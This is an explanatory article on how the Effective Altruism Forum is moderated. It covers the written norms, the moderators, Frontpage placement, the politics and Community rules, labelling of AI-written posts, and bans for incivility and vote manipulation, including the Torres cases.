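# Moderation on the Effective Altruism Forum

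## The Forum, its moderators and its written rules

The Effective Altruism Forum (the Forum) is the main public discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. Its users write about global health, animal welfare, the risks of artificial intelligence and the state of the movement. According to the Forum's wiki entry, *Effective Altruism Forum*, the site opened in 2014 with posts from an earlier group blog and was relaunched in 2018 with new code and a dedicated team. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the Forum on software that began with LessWrong, a neighbouring discussion forum.

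Anyone with an account can post, comment and vote. *How to use the Forum* (Wise, 2018) explained that an upvote adds to the author's karma and a downvote subtracts from it. Karma is a running score. Posts with more karma appear higher on the front page, and votes from users with more karma count for more. Users can also write quick takes, formerly called shortforms, which suit ideas too rough or too odd for a full post. Moderators also take part as ordinary users. When they comment officially, to warn somebody, lock a thread or announce a ban, the comment carries a label, and the EA Forum's public *Moderator Comments* page collects these comments.

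### Who moderates

In April 2022, Lizka Vaintrob put the Forum's rules on a single page, *Guide to norms on the Forum*. Vaintrob has since left the Forum's staff, and colleagues have revised the guide. Its list of moderators, dated 20 August 2025, has five names: JP Addison, Will Aldred, Toby Tremlett, Francis Burke and Sarah Cheng, the head moderator. Six more people serve as advisers.

The top of that list is out of date. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, Cheng (2026) announced in July 2026 that she was moving from CEA to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, and handing over both the Forum and the moderation team to Tremlett. Cheng's profile still describes her as a Forum moderator, so she seems to have given up the leadership but stayed on as a moderator. Tremlett's profile gives the title EA Forum Product Lead and lists moderator decisions among the duties. It also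 has a notice that Tremlett would be away, probably for all of September.

Cheng estimated that CEA's work on the Forum, including moderation, took the equivalent of about five full-time staff before the 2025 cuts, about two after them, and a little over one and a half in 2026. The team has since written about hiring another content manager.

CEA also pays for the moderation, which creates a conflict of interest when a thread concerns CEA. Under the policy in *EA Forum moderator conflict of interest policy* (Cheng, 2025), CEA's full employees should prefer to let an outside moderator run such a case, and the team should generally lean against moderating criticism of CEA. Cheng added that the head moderator, then a CEA employee, could always influence a decision, for example by vetoing it. Tremlett, who also works for CEA, is presumably in the same position.

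### The guide to norms

The guide begins with four instructions: be kind, stay on topic, be honest, and be willing to change your mind.

Kindness requires at least civility. Users may not sneer or be snarky, and they should generally assume good faith. Moderators may delete unnecessary rudeness and may warn or ban people for it. Lizka describes disagreement about substance, however, as "fine and expected".

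Staying on topic means writing about how to improve the world, not spamming, and not steering conversations toward irrelevant subjects. Job advertisements are welcome if they are more informative than promotional and make their connection to EA clear. Privately messaging more than ten strangers about the same subject counts as spam. Some loosely related posts stay up in the Personal Blog, a less visible category.

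Under the honesty instruction, users must not lie, mislead or manipulate, and they should convey their uncertainty and "the true reasons behind your beliefs" as far as they can. Someone who gives a respectable argument for a conclusion they hold for other reasons would fall short of this, even if every sentence in the argument were true.

Willingness to change one's mind is the hardest of the four to police because it is an attitude, and any single comment gives little evidence of it. The guide lists it among the essentials, among the things the moderators encourage, and among the softer norms (under things that people seem to forget), but sets no specific penalty for it in any of these places.

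That repetition points to a general untidiness. The guide has a part headed "Strong discussion norms", with the note that the moderators enforce these, and a part for softer norms and tips. But the strong part itself contains a list of things the moderators merely encourage, such as a generous approach, clarity about one's reasons, and the "scout mindset" (wanting to see what is there more than wanting one's side to win). Nobody could sensibly receive a ban for lacking a scout mindset. The penalties belong to the neighbouring list of things that moderators discourage and "may delete or edit out". On it are:

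- unnecessary rudeness or offensiveness, deliberate flamebait and trolling;
- material that advocates major harm or illegal activity, or that readers may easily take that way;
- information hazards, meaning information that could do damage if it spread;
- deliberate misinformation or manipulation;
- spam, unrelated advertising and clickbait titles, down to titles in capitals and needless numbers;
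- hate speech, harassment and threats of violence;
- any other behaviour that interferes with good discussion, with mass-downvoting as the example.

Under the softer norms, writers should put a summary at the top of a long post, explain jargon, make concrete predictions, and avoid inflammatory examples that are not central to the point. When they argue, they should answer the strongest plausible reading of what the other person wrote. They do not need credentials or polished writing, and they may leave a discussion without replying to everyone.

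Lizka also states that the norms matter more, and that moderators will enforce them more, on more sensitive topics. In a heated discussion, each new comment should be more thoughtful and substantive than usual. The guide contains little argument for this, but moderators have given reasons in live threads. In the EA Forum's *Moderator Comments*, Tremlett reminds one thread of the civility rules because the subject is heated and new users may be joining. In another, which touches on falling fertility, Tremlett asks people not to assume each other's values or backgrounds. Strangers misread a sharp sentence more easily than colleagues do, and one misreading tends to provoke the next. Stricter enforcement on sensitive topics is somewhat less predictable, however. A remark that passes in a thread about spreadsheet methods might draw a warning in a thread about abortion, and the guide has no scale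 for judging this in advance.

Several rules protect particular people. The ban on hate speech covers content that promotes hatred based on identity. It seems to have come out of experience: after banning a user for what they called an extremely racist comment, the moderators wrote that they would probably revise the norms to discourage such behaviour explicitly. Harassment has a definition in a footnote. Menacing someone, directing abuse at them, following them around the site or urging others to do so all count, as does anything else that would discourage "a reasonable person from participating". Criticism, disagreement and ordinary downvotes do not. (The footnote is badly edited, and at one point threats and mass-downvoting head a list of things that are *not* harassment. The main text rules out both.)

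Users may not reveal the real name of anyone who is anonymous on the Forum or elsewhere on the internet. For other personal details, the moderators consider how sensitive the information is, how relevant it is to a discussion that matters for EA, and how public it already is (*An update to our policies on revealing personal information*, 2023). Instead of removing a detail, they sometimes encode it with rot13, a simple letter substitution that hides the text from search engines but lets readers decode it.

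Under the guide, deliberate misgendering breaks the rules, but a mistake is acceptable if the person who made it accepts correction. People who correct others should not assume malice without good reason. Deadnaming means using a name that a person has given up, often after a gender transition. The moderators follow Wikipedia's practice, which is that a writer may mention a former name once, for clarity, if the person was publicly known by it, and should otherwise leave it out.

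Most of these rules are newer than the site. In a 2021 thread that began *Has anyone else noticed that the EA Forum moderation is quite intense of late?*, the user who had proposed the Forum's original moderation criteria recalled them as spam, abuse, guilt-trips and socially or ecologically destructive advocacy. The last version of the 2018 guidance, before the present guide replaced it, already covered rudeness and "other behavior that interferes with good discourse", but had no clauses on hate speech, misgendering or revealing names. In that guidance, Wise asked for writing that was "accurate, kind, and relevant". The current formula replaces "accurate" with "honest", which changes the meaning because a careful person can be inaccurate without being dishonest.

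### Civility, honesty and good faith

The guide contains no formal definitions of its main terms, and moderators sometimes run them together. Its instructions do support a fairly exact distinction.

Civility concerns how a writer treats the other people in the conversation. Writers are honest when what they convey matches what they believe, so someone who makes a sincere error is still being honest, but someone who uses a true statement to leave a false impression is not. Writers act in good faith when they are trying to find something out or explain it, respond to what others wrote, and would accept a correction.

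A person can easily show civility, honesty or good faith without showing all three. A fundraiser who courteously writes that a programme reached 10,000 families, knowing that most of them received only a leaflet, is civil but dishonest. A reader who replies that the figure is garbage, means it, and shows the arithmetic is honest but rude. Someone who politely asks an author the same question for the tenth time, after it has been answered, to wear the author down may be acting in bad faith without having written anything false or impolite.

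Motives are hard to see, so moderators need some outward sign of them. *Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model* (Heitmayer, 2026) analysed 32 interviews with Reddit moderators, who together oversaw 123 communities. These moderators considered people to be in "bad faith" if they repeatedly refused to repair their violations of the norms. By this test, one nasty comment proves little, and the main evidence is how the person behaves after somebody objects. The study covered Reddit rather than the Forum, but the Forum's moderators could use the same test because it depends on a record of conduct.

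Rudeness is easier to see in a comment than deception, so moderators probably catch rude but sincere comments more often than polite but deceptive ones. The little evidence available is consistent with this. In the 2021 thread on intense moderation, Aaron Gertler, then lead moderator, estimated that about half of the team's warnings concerned rudeness or insults.

Four small cases show how moderators apply the terms. In the mildest, they removed a post whose author made a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from guessed quantities) of the chance of finding a suitable partner, and linked to a dating profile. The post was off topic, but nobody accused the author of being unkind or untruthful. The moderators suggested other places for it and took no further action. Before the 2018 rebuild, Hesketh-Rowe, Melchin and Wise had already announced in *Meta notes on EA Forum moderation* that they would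 remove posts of a personal nature.

In the EA Forum's *Moderator Comments*, Addison publicly warned a user named NobodyInteresting for a comment that fell short on both "civility and engaging in good faith". Addison acknowledged that the comment alone would not have merited a public warning, and that a downvote and a private message would have been enough. Addison gave the warning because the team has "less tolerance for users who have not yet shown that they can engage productively". So a newcomer can receive a public warning for a comment that would earn an established user a private message. Heitmayer found something similar on Reddit, where moderators put excluding bad-faith participants ahead of treating everyone equally. In 2021, however, a Forum moderator, writing in a personal capacity, opposed giving "valued" users more room to bend the rules. The two positions are compatible only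 if a user's record affects how moderators respond to a violation but not whether they find one.

The moderators banned Dubious Altruist for three months, mainly because of the user's record. They had already warned the user about repeated incivility when the user posted another comment that Cheng, writing as a moderator, called "clearly unnecessarily rude". Cheng's announcement does not accuse the user of dishonesty; persistent rudeness was enough for the ban. Failing to change after a warning is close to what the Reddit moderators meant by bad faith.

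The remaining case concerns how far users must assume good faith. When a thread turned to people's motives, Addison stepped in without issuing a warning. He did not claim that motives are never relevant, but said that raising them "immediately becomes personal" and that people are more likely to learn something by discussing the arguments. This seems the right reading of the guide, which asks users to assume good faith only "in general", so a user with evidence of a hidden interest may say so. Addison said he was giving the advice with his moderation hat off, but the comment carries the moderator label, and a reader could reasonably wonder how optional the advice was.

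### The team's principles

In February 2025 Addison published a section of the moderators' internal handbook. Lizka and another former staff member had written it, and it had changed little in two years. *Some moderation team principles* (Addison and Lizka, 2025) describes the section as aspirational. Its aim is a Forum where users can expect that others "won't twist your words, won't call you names", where nobody has to fend off trolls alone, and where discussion stays relevant and honest.

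They give equal weight to the opposite danger. "Over-moderation can be dangerous", they write, because users who fear arbitrary public warnings, or bans they cannot understand, will stop doing useful things such as engaging critically with what others post. Selective over-moderation would also let in the moderators' own biases. They therefore say moderators should ask whether a user is criticising something the moderators like, and whether an unusual intervention would make sense as a general policy. Moderators should be sad when they ban someone. Their decisions should also pass an "onion test", meaning that people who know the Forum well should not be surprised or upset by what they find when they look deeper.

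The same document says moderators should act quickly and clearly, because doing so can stop a thread from getting worse and reassures people on the receiving end of incivility that they are not alone. Moderators should therefore propose a course of action instead of only asking questions, and should sometimes vote, accept the disagreement and publish an imperfect comment. It is difficult to do this while also considering every way they might have the facts wrong.

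Addison and Lizka handle the tension by requiring consultation only for more serious actions. A moderator can generally leave a suggestion or a warning without checking with anyone, but must consult the rest of the team before imposing a ban or other restriction. This is a sensible division of labour for a small team. Its weak point is public warnings, which a moderator can generally issue alone, even though the harm Addison and Lizka describe begins with moderators who "warn or shame" users "in front of others".

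Under the principles, the team also tries to appear mostly unified, settles most disagreements in private and does not reveal which moderator held which view. To avoid implying a consensus that does not exist, moderators may speak for the whole team only with its agreement, so many official comments are the view of one moderator.

### Norms or rules?

Some users object to the word "norm". One, commenting on a list of moderation announcements, found it jarring to read that someone had been banned for "violating a norm", because the word suggests an informal agreement within a community. The user asked why the moderators did not say "rules" instead. Another user later called the usage a little disingenuous.

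The moderators' word is defensible. Much of the guide is advice, and phrases such as "unnecessary rudeness" call for judgement, unlike a speed limit. Gertler, replying to the complaints of 2021, planned to write "we suggest that" more often and "please don't do this" less often, to make clear that the team was trying to maintain norms "rather than cracking down on individual users".

The objectors are right, though, about the enforced part of the guide. Norms usually grow out of what people do and are enforced by disapproval, whereas here a small team writes the text, revises it and excludes people who break it. Lizka's text itself uses the word "rules", in a heading on pseudonymous accounts and in an offer to discuss how a deleted post "broke our rules". The choice of word matters most to newcomers, who need to know which parts of the guide can get them banned. One newcomer with long experience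 of other forums complained in a comment on Wise's guidance that they had looked for a set of rules before signing up and found none, and asked what exactly the moderators meant by "rude". A former moderator replied that fuller definitions would make the guidance less concise. The guide has grown much longer since then but still doesn't define "rude".

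## Which posts appear on the Frontpage

Moderators also decide where on the site a post appears, and they can do this without accusing its author of breaking a norm. The most valuable place is the Frontpage, the list of posts that visitors see by default. The main alternative is Personal Blog, a category of posts that stay public but appear in that list only if a reader changes the settings.

### From first post to Frontpage

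Moderators review the first post or comment of every new user. According to the EA Forum's policy on AI-written text (2026), most posts that are not spam then go to the Frontpage and a minority go to Personal Blog. Moderators may also ban the user, mostly for clear spam. A first post generally stays off the Frontpage until somebody has checked it for spam and breaches of the norms, so a newcomer may hear nothing for a while after publishing.

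The EA Forum warns newcomers on its welcome page that moderators often move first posts to Personal Blog for breaking the site's norms. It recommends starting with a comment or a quick take, or asking the moderators for feedback on an idea, but labels this an opinion and not a rule.

Every post, even one by an experienced user, used to start in Personal Blog and reach the Frontpage only if a moderator promoted it. In a comment on one of the EA Forum team's updates, a user complained that a long review of the year's AI work had taken four days and several emails to reach the Frontpage, by which time about a third of the remaining giving season had passed. The user suggested letting anyone with more than 1,000 karma post there directly. By 2024, at least some posts appeared on the Frontpage first and were moved off it later.

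Personal Blog is meant for posts on topics outside EA, or without a clear connection to doing good effectively. The EA Forum's *The Frontpage/Community distinction*, last revised in 2019, also lists advice on personal health, advertisements for local events, commercial promotions, drafts published by accident, and posts whose authors asked for a smaller audience. It states that moderators sort posts by topic, not quality. That is no longer quite true. In the 2026 policy, the moderators write that over the past year they have been moving low-quality posts to Personal Blog more often, to save readers' time.

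A Personal Blog post remains visible on the All Posts page, the author's profile and the Recent Discussion feed, according to *How to use the Forum*, and on the pages for any topics it is tagged with, according to the guide to norms. Readers can also change their Personal Blog filter from "Hidden" to "Neutral" to see these posts on their Frontpage like any others. The team has repeatedly found that few people change settings of this kind, so the default matters a great deal.

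### Politics

The EA Forum team adopted its politics rule in August 2020, during a US presidential campaign. The team did not prohibit any political content, but argued that partisan discussion tends to polarise public forums, takes up a lot of attention and turns emotional, so the Forum would be healthier if it gave politics less space.

A post titled "Why effective altruists should vote for candidate Y" goes to Personal Blog. A post about a campaign to increase Canadian development aid can go on the Frontpage, because the policy is directly connected to a core EA cause. General methods for scoring any candidate are also eligible, but a neutral request for opinions about one candidate is not, because the answers will mostly be advocacy. When a user asked about vote-trading, in which voters in different places agree to swap votes, the reply was that a post about it would be fine, but a post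 defending a reform only because it would help one party would not.

The team reserved the right to make exceptions, jokingly giving the example of the "Destroy Human Civilization" party leading the polls in a nuclear-armed country. An exception for high stakes is hard to apply, because people who feel strongly about an election often think the stakes are that high.

During the 2024 US presidential campaign, a user compared the two candidates on AI governance, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and concern for people abroad, and urged American readers to vote accordingly. The post had 23 karma after about an hour. Moderators then moved it to Personal Blog, and it began to attract less attention. The user complained in *Politics and the EA Forum*, arguing that the election would almost surely matter more to EA causes than any other event that year, and that a community unable to discuss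 it rationally had a serious problem.

Some users agreed and saw a double standard, since long and bitter threads about disputes within the community had stayed on the Frontpage. Others made the same comparison but wanted those threads to be less visible too. One user distrusted karma as a substitute for moderation because posts that provoke righteous anger often score well. Another pointed out that the Forum's parent organisation at the time was a charity, and that US law restricts partisan activity by charities, so moderators might create a legal problem if they chose which candidates' supporters deserved the Frontpage.

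When asked for evidence that political threads had harmed the Forum, one defender of the rule conceded that the threads had been quite civilised, but credited the policy and the culture for this. That explanation is hard to test without relaxing the rule for a time, which another user proposed. Still, the part about candidates is practical to apply, because a moderator can recognise "vote for X" without deciding whether the case for X is any good. The part about policies with only a "tenuous connection" to EA causes requires much more judgement.

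### Posts about the community

The Forum has handled posts about the EA movement itself in three different ways. At first, Community was a category alongside Frontpage and Personal Blog. The Frontpage was for ideas likely to remain relevant in five or ten years, while organisational updates, criticism of particular organisations and arguments about the movement belonged in Community. This was partly so that newcomers could meet the main ideas before seeing discussions that might seem insular.

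The team later replaced the Community category with a tag that each reader could filter. Posts with this tag were hidden by default for new accounts. By 2022, however, Community posts were competing with other posts on the Frontpage and usually doing well.

In its proposal for a third arrangement, the EA Forum team explained that karma favors posts about the movement, even if users don't think community matters are especially important. Nearly every user has at least a slight interest in the movement and can form an opinion about it, so these posts get votes from across the Forum. A technical post on poultry vaccines, for example, might be far more useful to its forty readers and still rank well below. People had also been telling the team for over a year that they got drawn into arguments they later regretted reading. The team illustrated these complaints with quotations that it said it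 had made up. It had already tried topic filters, a lower weighting for new and logged-out readers, a selection of curated posts, and small subforums, but none of them solved the problem.

In February 2023 the EA Forum team began testing a separate section for Community posts. It sat lower on the home page and showed three posts at a time, and comments on Community posts no longer appeared in Recent Discussion. The Community tag covered posts that were mainly relevant to "the EA community as a phenomenon", rather than to a field of research or an organisation working directly on a problem. Only moderators and the facilitators who assist them could apply or remove the tag, because the team feared that authors would try to keep their posts out of the section. That fear was reasonable, and it implies that the team thought a place in the section was worth less than one on the Frontpage.

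One user pointed out that criticism of EA overlaps heavily with Community and thought it would look bad to give such posts "second-class status" automatically. Another thought that people had good reason to be drawn to these discussions after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor, and that moving the discussions might make people feel silenced. The team had begun its own list of risks with a similar worry, that the community might miss conversations it needed to have, including those that hold its main institutions to account.

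The EA Forum team announced in March that it would keep the section, and described the feedback as overwhelmingly positive. Lizka later published figures from the survey, which had 45 responses on a scale from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive). About 73% were above the midpoint and about 16% below it. The team also reported that its engagement measures had stayed within the limits it had set, and that engagement with Community posts had not fallen significantly relative to other posts. A discussion of a *TIME* article about sexual harassment in EA had 159 comments.

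In *Forum update* (2023), the EA Forum team wrote that by May the relative engagement on Community posts had gone down a lot from its earlier peaks. The team could not tell whether this was because of the section or because there was less to argue about. One user had pointed out in March that comparing engagement before and after a change cannot establish the cause. In this case, the earlier period included the aftermath of FTX. The survey is also limited, because its 45 respondents chose to take part and the site had nearly 10,000 monthly users.

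Lizka also made a rough comparison of posts in the Forum's weekly email digest, which Lizka chose with little regard to karma. Excluding the top few in each issue, Community posts averaged about 100 karma and other posts about 80. So the section had not kept good Community posts from getting votes, at least among those Lizka noticed.

The team considered exempting organisations' updates from the Community section, as some readers wanted. It decided against this because a charity's account of its own work would then appear on the Frontpage, while a critic's reply would stay in Community.

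The Community section has been collapsed by default since March 2023. Readers can expand it, and the site remembers that choice, or they can remove it from the home page. The section later grew from three posts to five, and since May 2023 Community posts with fewer than ten comments have appeared in Recent Discussion again. Despite fears that the section would bury important arguments, the largest ones still attract readers wherever they appear. But a modest, well-supported criticism by an unknown author depends much more on casual readers, who may never open a collapsed section.

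### The Bostrom thread

A few weeks before that test, the moderators had used Personal Blog to contain discussion of a single controversy. In January 2023, many Forum posts discussed the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had just apologised for an email from about 26 years earlier in which he endorsed a crude statement that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The EA Forum team opened one thread for the subject and announced that it would mark all other posts about it as Personal Blog. It said this was its first use of the method for an event that dominated discussion, and asked for feedback.

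The team also warned that votes in the thread might not represent the Forum's usual readers. Many people had created accounts in the week before to vote and comment. Believers in "human biodiversity", a label for claims about inherited differences between races, were also known to organise votes on sites that discussed the topic.

The thread drew 210 comments. Gathering them in one place kept the rest of the Frontpage usable and left the argument open to anyone interested. But it disadvantaged people with something longer to say, who could publish either a separate essay that most readers would not see or a comment that had to compete with 200 others. And if outsiders were distorting the votes, the order of the comments was a poor guide to which ones deserved reading.

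### The post about Eliezer Yudkowsky

In August 2023 a user called Omnizoid posted a long attack on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer whose warnings about AI have influenced many people in EA. Omnizoid argued that Yudkowsky was overconfident and badly wrong about consciousness, decision theory and animal minds, and so readers should defer to him less. The original version was abusive in places, describing Yudkowsky's view as "a house of cards" and referring to his followers' "nonsense".

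Lizka wrote in a moderator comment that the post made some good points about overconfidence and deference but was unnecessarily inflammatory and had a misleading title. Lizka then announced that the moderators had moved it to Personal Blog because "the connection to EA and doing good better is not that clear".

So the comment was mostly about tone, while the stated reason for the move was relevance. One user asked how a post with good points about deference to an influential figure in EA could lack a clear connection to EA, and whether its tone had anything to do with its category. Another argued that if people rely on Yudkowsky's judgement about AI, evidence that he is often wrong should change what they believe about it. The most popular objection was to the procedure. Its author thought there should be a high bar for official action against criticism of EA's leaders when the criticism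 has real substance, and that the move "substantially buries" it. (The wider charge that moderators are harder on critics has a section of its own below.)

Omnizoid, by contrast, accepted the decision and removed the phrases that Lizka had quoted. Other users were almost evenly divided. Lorenzo Buonanno, the moderator who had pushed hardest for the move, reported that 21 people had agreed with the moderator comment and 18 had disagreed. A few days later, after the edits and further argument, 22 agreed and 23 disagreed. Buonanno suspected that these votes understated support, since people content with a decision are less likely to comment or even see the announcement. The votes might equally have overstated support, because some of those who agreed may have been endorsing the remarks about tone rather than the move.

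The moderators took more than a week to reply properly, and their accounts differed. Lizka called the note about Personal Blog "unambiguously bad". Somebody had proposed the reason in the moderators' private chat, and Lizka had not questioned it because of a wish to avoid delay. Lizka was less sure about the move itself, but thought that they "probably" should not have made it and that the bigger problem was how messy the category was. Buonanno thought the decision was probably a mistake but not a blunder. Buonanno had failed to see how much Yudkowsky mattered to EA, and might have overreacted after watching people enjoy hating Yudkowsky for more than ten years. In retrospect, Buonanno would have asked the author to cut the insults and perhaps explain the practical relevance.

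Lizka moved the post back to the Frontpage category but doubted that this changed anything, because the post was also tagged Community and, as far as Lizka could tell, posts in the Community section stayed there whatever their category. Buonanno had likewise found the post still visible to logged-out readers, with only a small icon marking it as Personal Blog, and wondered whether this was a bug. If they were right, moving the post to Personal Blog had not hidden it, and the objectors were wrong about the effect. The objectors still had a good case against the reason given for the move. People writing later criticisms would read the announcement and learn that a post about an influential thinker's reliability might not count as relevant to EA.

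### AI-written text

The most recent change to the Frontpage concerns AI-generated text. The first version of the team's policy required authors to disclose at the top of a post if such text made up more than 10% of the finished post. Using AI for research or for comments on a draft did not count.

The policy's author describes this as a "liberal" approach between banning AI-written posts and leaving everything to karma. A ban would have hurt writers who find AI helpful for conveying their ideas, and some readers don't mind AI-written posts. Relying on karma alone would have wasted readers' time, because an AI-written post can look good but turn out, on a closer reading, to contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. LessWrong went somewhat further and required authors to put AI-written text inside labelled sections.

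Disclosures of AI use were unreliable. Some people added needless notices when they had used no AI or had used it only for research, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. The moderators had meanwhile been checking posts privately with Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote, and found it "remarkably accurate".

Version 2, of 3 July 2026, therefore replaced compulsory disclosure with automatic scanning. Pangram checks each new post, and the site gives it one of four results: no label, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The team uses broad bands to avoid relying on exact scores, and has set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can see their result before posting by saving a draft, and dispute it by emailing the moderators or reporting their own post.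 Comments and quick takes are not labelled, though the team would like people to disclose AI use there. The policy does not apply to older posts.

Moderators decide whether a post appears on the Frontpage based on its quality and relevance, and an AI label does not by itself keep it off. However, they consider fully AI-written posts "overwhelmingly likely" to fail on one or the other. The policy recommends uses such as developing an idea with an AI over several drafts to produce a good post. Someone who has an AI expand an outline and posts the bad result unedited can expect it to go to Personal Blog. Feeding popular posts to an AI to produce thoughtful-looking replies is likely to lead to a ban for spam.

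The EA Forum's guide to norms gives the old rule, with its 10% threshold, and refers authors to the policy for details. A writer who followed only the guide under version 2 would do some unnecessary work but break no rules.

Users had argued about labels since the first version. The main defender of labels compared them to ingredient lists on food. This user wanted to know who had written a post, which readers cannot tell from the text even if they can judge the argument for themselves. The user thought part of the point of a forum was to learn how other people think. They also found AI prose repetitive and were willing to lose some decent posts to keep human voices.

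One user replied that the comparison with food fails because readers can inspect every word of a post but can't see what is in a sausage. Another asked why an AI ghostwriter deserved more attention than the junior researchers who have long written up their seniors' ideas. A third thought the line was in the wrong place, because an author can copy an AI's false findings into their own prose and get no label, while someone who checks every claim and works through many drafts with an AI may get one. Labels could also make readers dismiss a post before reading it, and so push authors toward methods that avoid the label but produce worse work. The moderator who wrote the policy replied that it was partly intended to discourage AI drafting slightly, and expected this to make posts worse only rarely.

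The best argument for labels is that they save time for readers who want to skip AI prose, and readers who don't mind it lose nothing. The case is much weaker if people treat the label as a judgment of quality, since Pangram estimates whether a person or an AI wrote the text, and its estimate doesn't show whether the author checked the facts. The team has also given no error rate to support its confidence in the detector. Moderators have already banned one user by mistake over suspected AI text (see the next section), and a person who wrote every word of a post has no easy way to prove it.

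## How bans are decided, announced and appealed

An author whose post is moved to Personal Blog can keep writing. To restrict an author without a ban, moderators can warn them privately or in the thread, remove a post, lock a discussion, or set a rate limit, which caps how often someone may post or comment. Bans range from one month to indefinite.

Bans used to be rare. In 2021 Gertler, commenting as a moderator on *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, counted two since the 2018 relaunch, excluding bans on spammers. There have been many more since. Besides the three-month ban for persistent rudeness described earlier, Addison, Cheng and colleagues have announced a six-month ban for "flamebait and trolling". Will Aldred, who wrote that notice, was slightly worried about turning the Forum into an echo chamber, since the user had mostly been attacking what they saw as groupthink,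 but argued that trolls overrun most internet spaces unless somebody stops them.

A ban applies to the person, whichever account they use. One newcomer sent the team an abusive email because their first post had waited over a weekend for approval. The moderators banned the newcomer indefinitely, then banned two more accounts when the same person came back.

### Votes and multiple accounts

The Forum allows pseudonyms and multiple accounts, but Lizka's guide forbids using several accounts to vote twice on one item or to repeat a single opinion. The rules also forbid mass voting, which means voting on many of a user's contributions simply because that user wrote them. Moderators will "almost certainly" ban anyone they catch double voting or mass voting. As a practical test for mass downvoting, Tremlett has suggested that nobody should downvote a user's posts faster than they could have read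 them.

The rules on canvassing are less strict. Users should avoid asking friends or colleagues to vote for a post, and asking them to downvote criticism of one's own work is worse. Users may share a link and say the post is good.

Moderators take fake votes seriously because authors use votes as feedback and readers use them to find what others valued. People usually fake votes with sockpuppets, which are extra accounts used to invent support, attack others or get around a ban.

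### How the moderators investigate

Votes are normally private, even from the site's administrators. If moderators suspect a breach, they may learn the IP address (a number that identifies an internet connection) behind a post or comment, a user's voting history, and who voted on a particular item. The guide restricts use of this information to cases of sockpuppets, mass downvoting, strongly suspected ban evasion and severe safety concerns.

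Two moderators, writing in a personal capacity, said that an engineer has to query the site's database to check an account's votes, since moderators cannot look them up themselves. Usually one developer examines the results and passes anonymised data to the moderators. If they think the case deserves a closer look, some of them learn who the user is, make a decision and contact the person. One of the two moderators estimated that the team checks a user's voting history no more than once or twice a month on average.

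In two vote-manipulation cases, some moderators had conflicts of interest with the suspect. The team told only some of its members who the suspect was, and the moderators who decided what to do saw only anonymised information. One user praised this and recommended hiding the name even when nobody has a conflict, but revealing it before moderators choose a penalty. That seems right, since moderators can judge whether two accounts voted on the same comment without knowing whose they are, but the length of a ban should depend partly on the person's earlier warnings.

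The moderators are deliberately vague about what makes them suspicious, because details would help people avoid detection. One user suggested that publishing the checks might deter people, as speed camera signs do, but conceded that this would fail if the checks were easy to get round. At least some of the checking is automatic. Another user reported a private warning after the system flagged how often they had voted on one person's comments. They thought it might be a false alarm, since they had read those comments to understand the person's thinking and had judged each one separately. Moderators cannot distinguish this from mass voting by the count alone, so a warning was a better first response than a ban.

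Moderators cannot read other people's direct messages, but some developers could, because the messages are not end-to-end encrypted and the site emails them to recipients by default. One moderator recommended Signal, an encrypted messaging app, for anything very private.

### Penalties for vote manipulation

The moderators have announced at least six bans for voting with more than one account.

| What the user did | Double votes | Ban |
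|---|---|---|
| Voted with two accounts on a single day, including for their own comments | 12 | One month |
| Voted with more than one account, and posed as two people in a thread | 13, mostly judged accidental | Two months |
| Voted with two accounts, including for their own comments | More than 200 | Six months |
| Voted with a duplicate account; a further account amplified the same votes | Not published | Six months |
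| Apparently used four extra accounts to vote and react on their own post | Not published | Six months |
| Used eight accounts in the dispute over Nonlinear, an EA organisation | Not published | Indefinite |

The number of double votes only partly explains the length of a ban. A user with thirteen was banned for a month longer than a user with twelve, although the moderators thought most of the thirteen were probably accidents because they were far apart in time. Two were deliberate upvotes of the user's own contributions. The user had also posed as two people in a conversation, which probably accounts for the extra month, since it deceives readers more directly than a vote does. Nobody reported the comment involved until it was seven months old.

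In the Nonlinear case, one person used multiple accounts to downvote the organisation's posts and comments and upvote its critics. One account had a username that mocked a living person. The moderators agreed that the name was unacceptable, but they hadn't noticed it before the investigation because the account had only voted.

The guide has no scale of penalties. After a one-month ban for double voting, a user who had thought bans usually started at six months asked whether this one was shorter because the votes were few and all cast on one day. The question matters because newcomers might take a one-month ban to mean that double voting is a minor offence.

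### Two long bans for evasion

Émile Torres, a prominent critic of EA, received a one-year ban in May 2021. A Forum post had responded to Torres's short book against longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future should be a moral priority. In the comments, a co-director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre, wrote that Torres had misrepresented themselves, perhaps unintentionally, as working there.

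Torres replied in the comments on *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* that this was a lie. Torres said that an old Facebook page had gone out of date, that Torres had corrected it and apologised, and that a forgotten LinkedIn profile had the same mistake. Torres swore, called the co-director a jerk and asked how he could keep his job, then apologised for getting angry and explained that "being lied about is upsetting".

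After seeing material from both people, the moderators concluded that the disputed claims were "open to interpretation but clearly not deliberate lies". They banned Torres until 12 May 2022 for the insults, the repeated accusations and a pattern of antagonism. They said the ban was unrelated to Torres's academic work, which others could still post and defend on the Forum. They also publicly warned one of Torres's accusers for making serious claims without evidence, although he had privately shown them that the claims were broadly correct. After users objected, Gertler apologised for calling this a warning but still thought that people should provide evidence for such accusations.

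In 2022 a user called Throwaway151 posted about the authorship of "Democratising Risk", a paper critical of EA. The moderators temporarily banned both Throwaway151 and Torres while they considered the thread. They later said that Throwaway151 had overstated the evidence, been slow to respond to counter-evidence and been uncivil. Throwaway151's ban soon expired. The moderators said they had "strong reason to believe" that Torres had used a second account to evade an earlier ban, and that they could no longer trust Torres to follow the norms. They banned Torres for 20 years, until 1 October 2042.

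In *The “Mark Fuentes” Article Is Libelous*, Torres alleges a coordinated campaign of harassment, defamation and threats, and compares claims by Throwaway151 with those of other accusers. If true, the allegations make Torres's anger easier to understand, but they don't show whether Torres used a second account. The moderators banned at least one of Torres's attackers for a month over a comment that speculated about mental illness and deadnamed and misgendered Torres.

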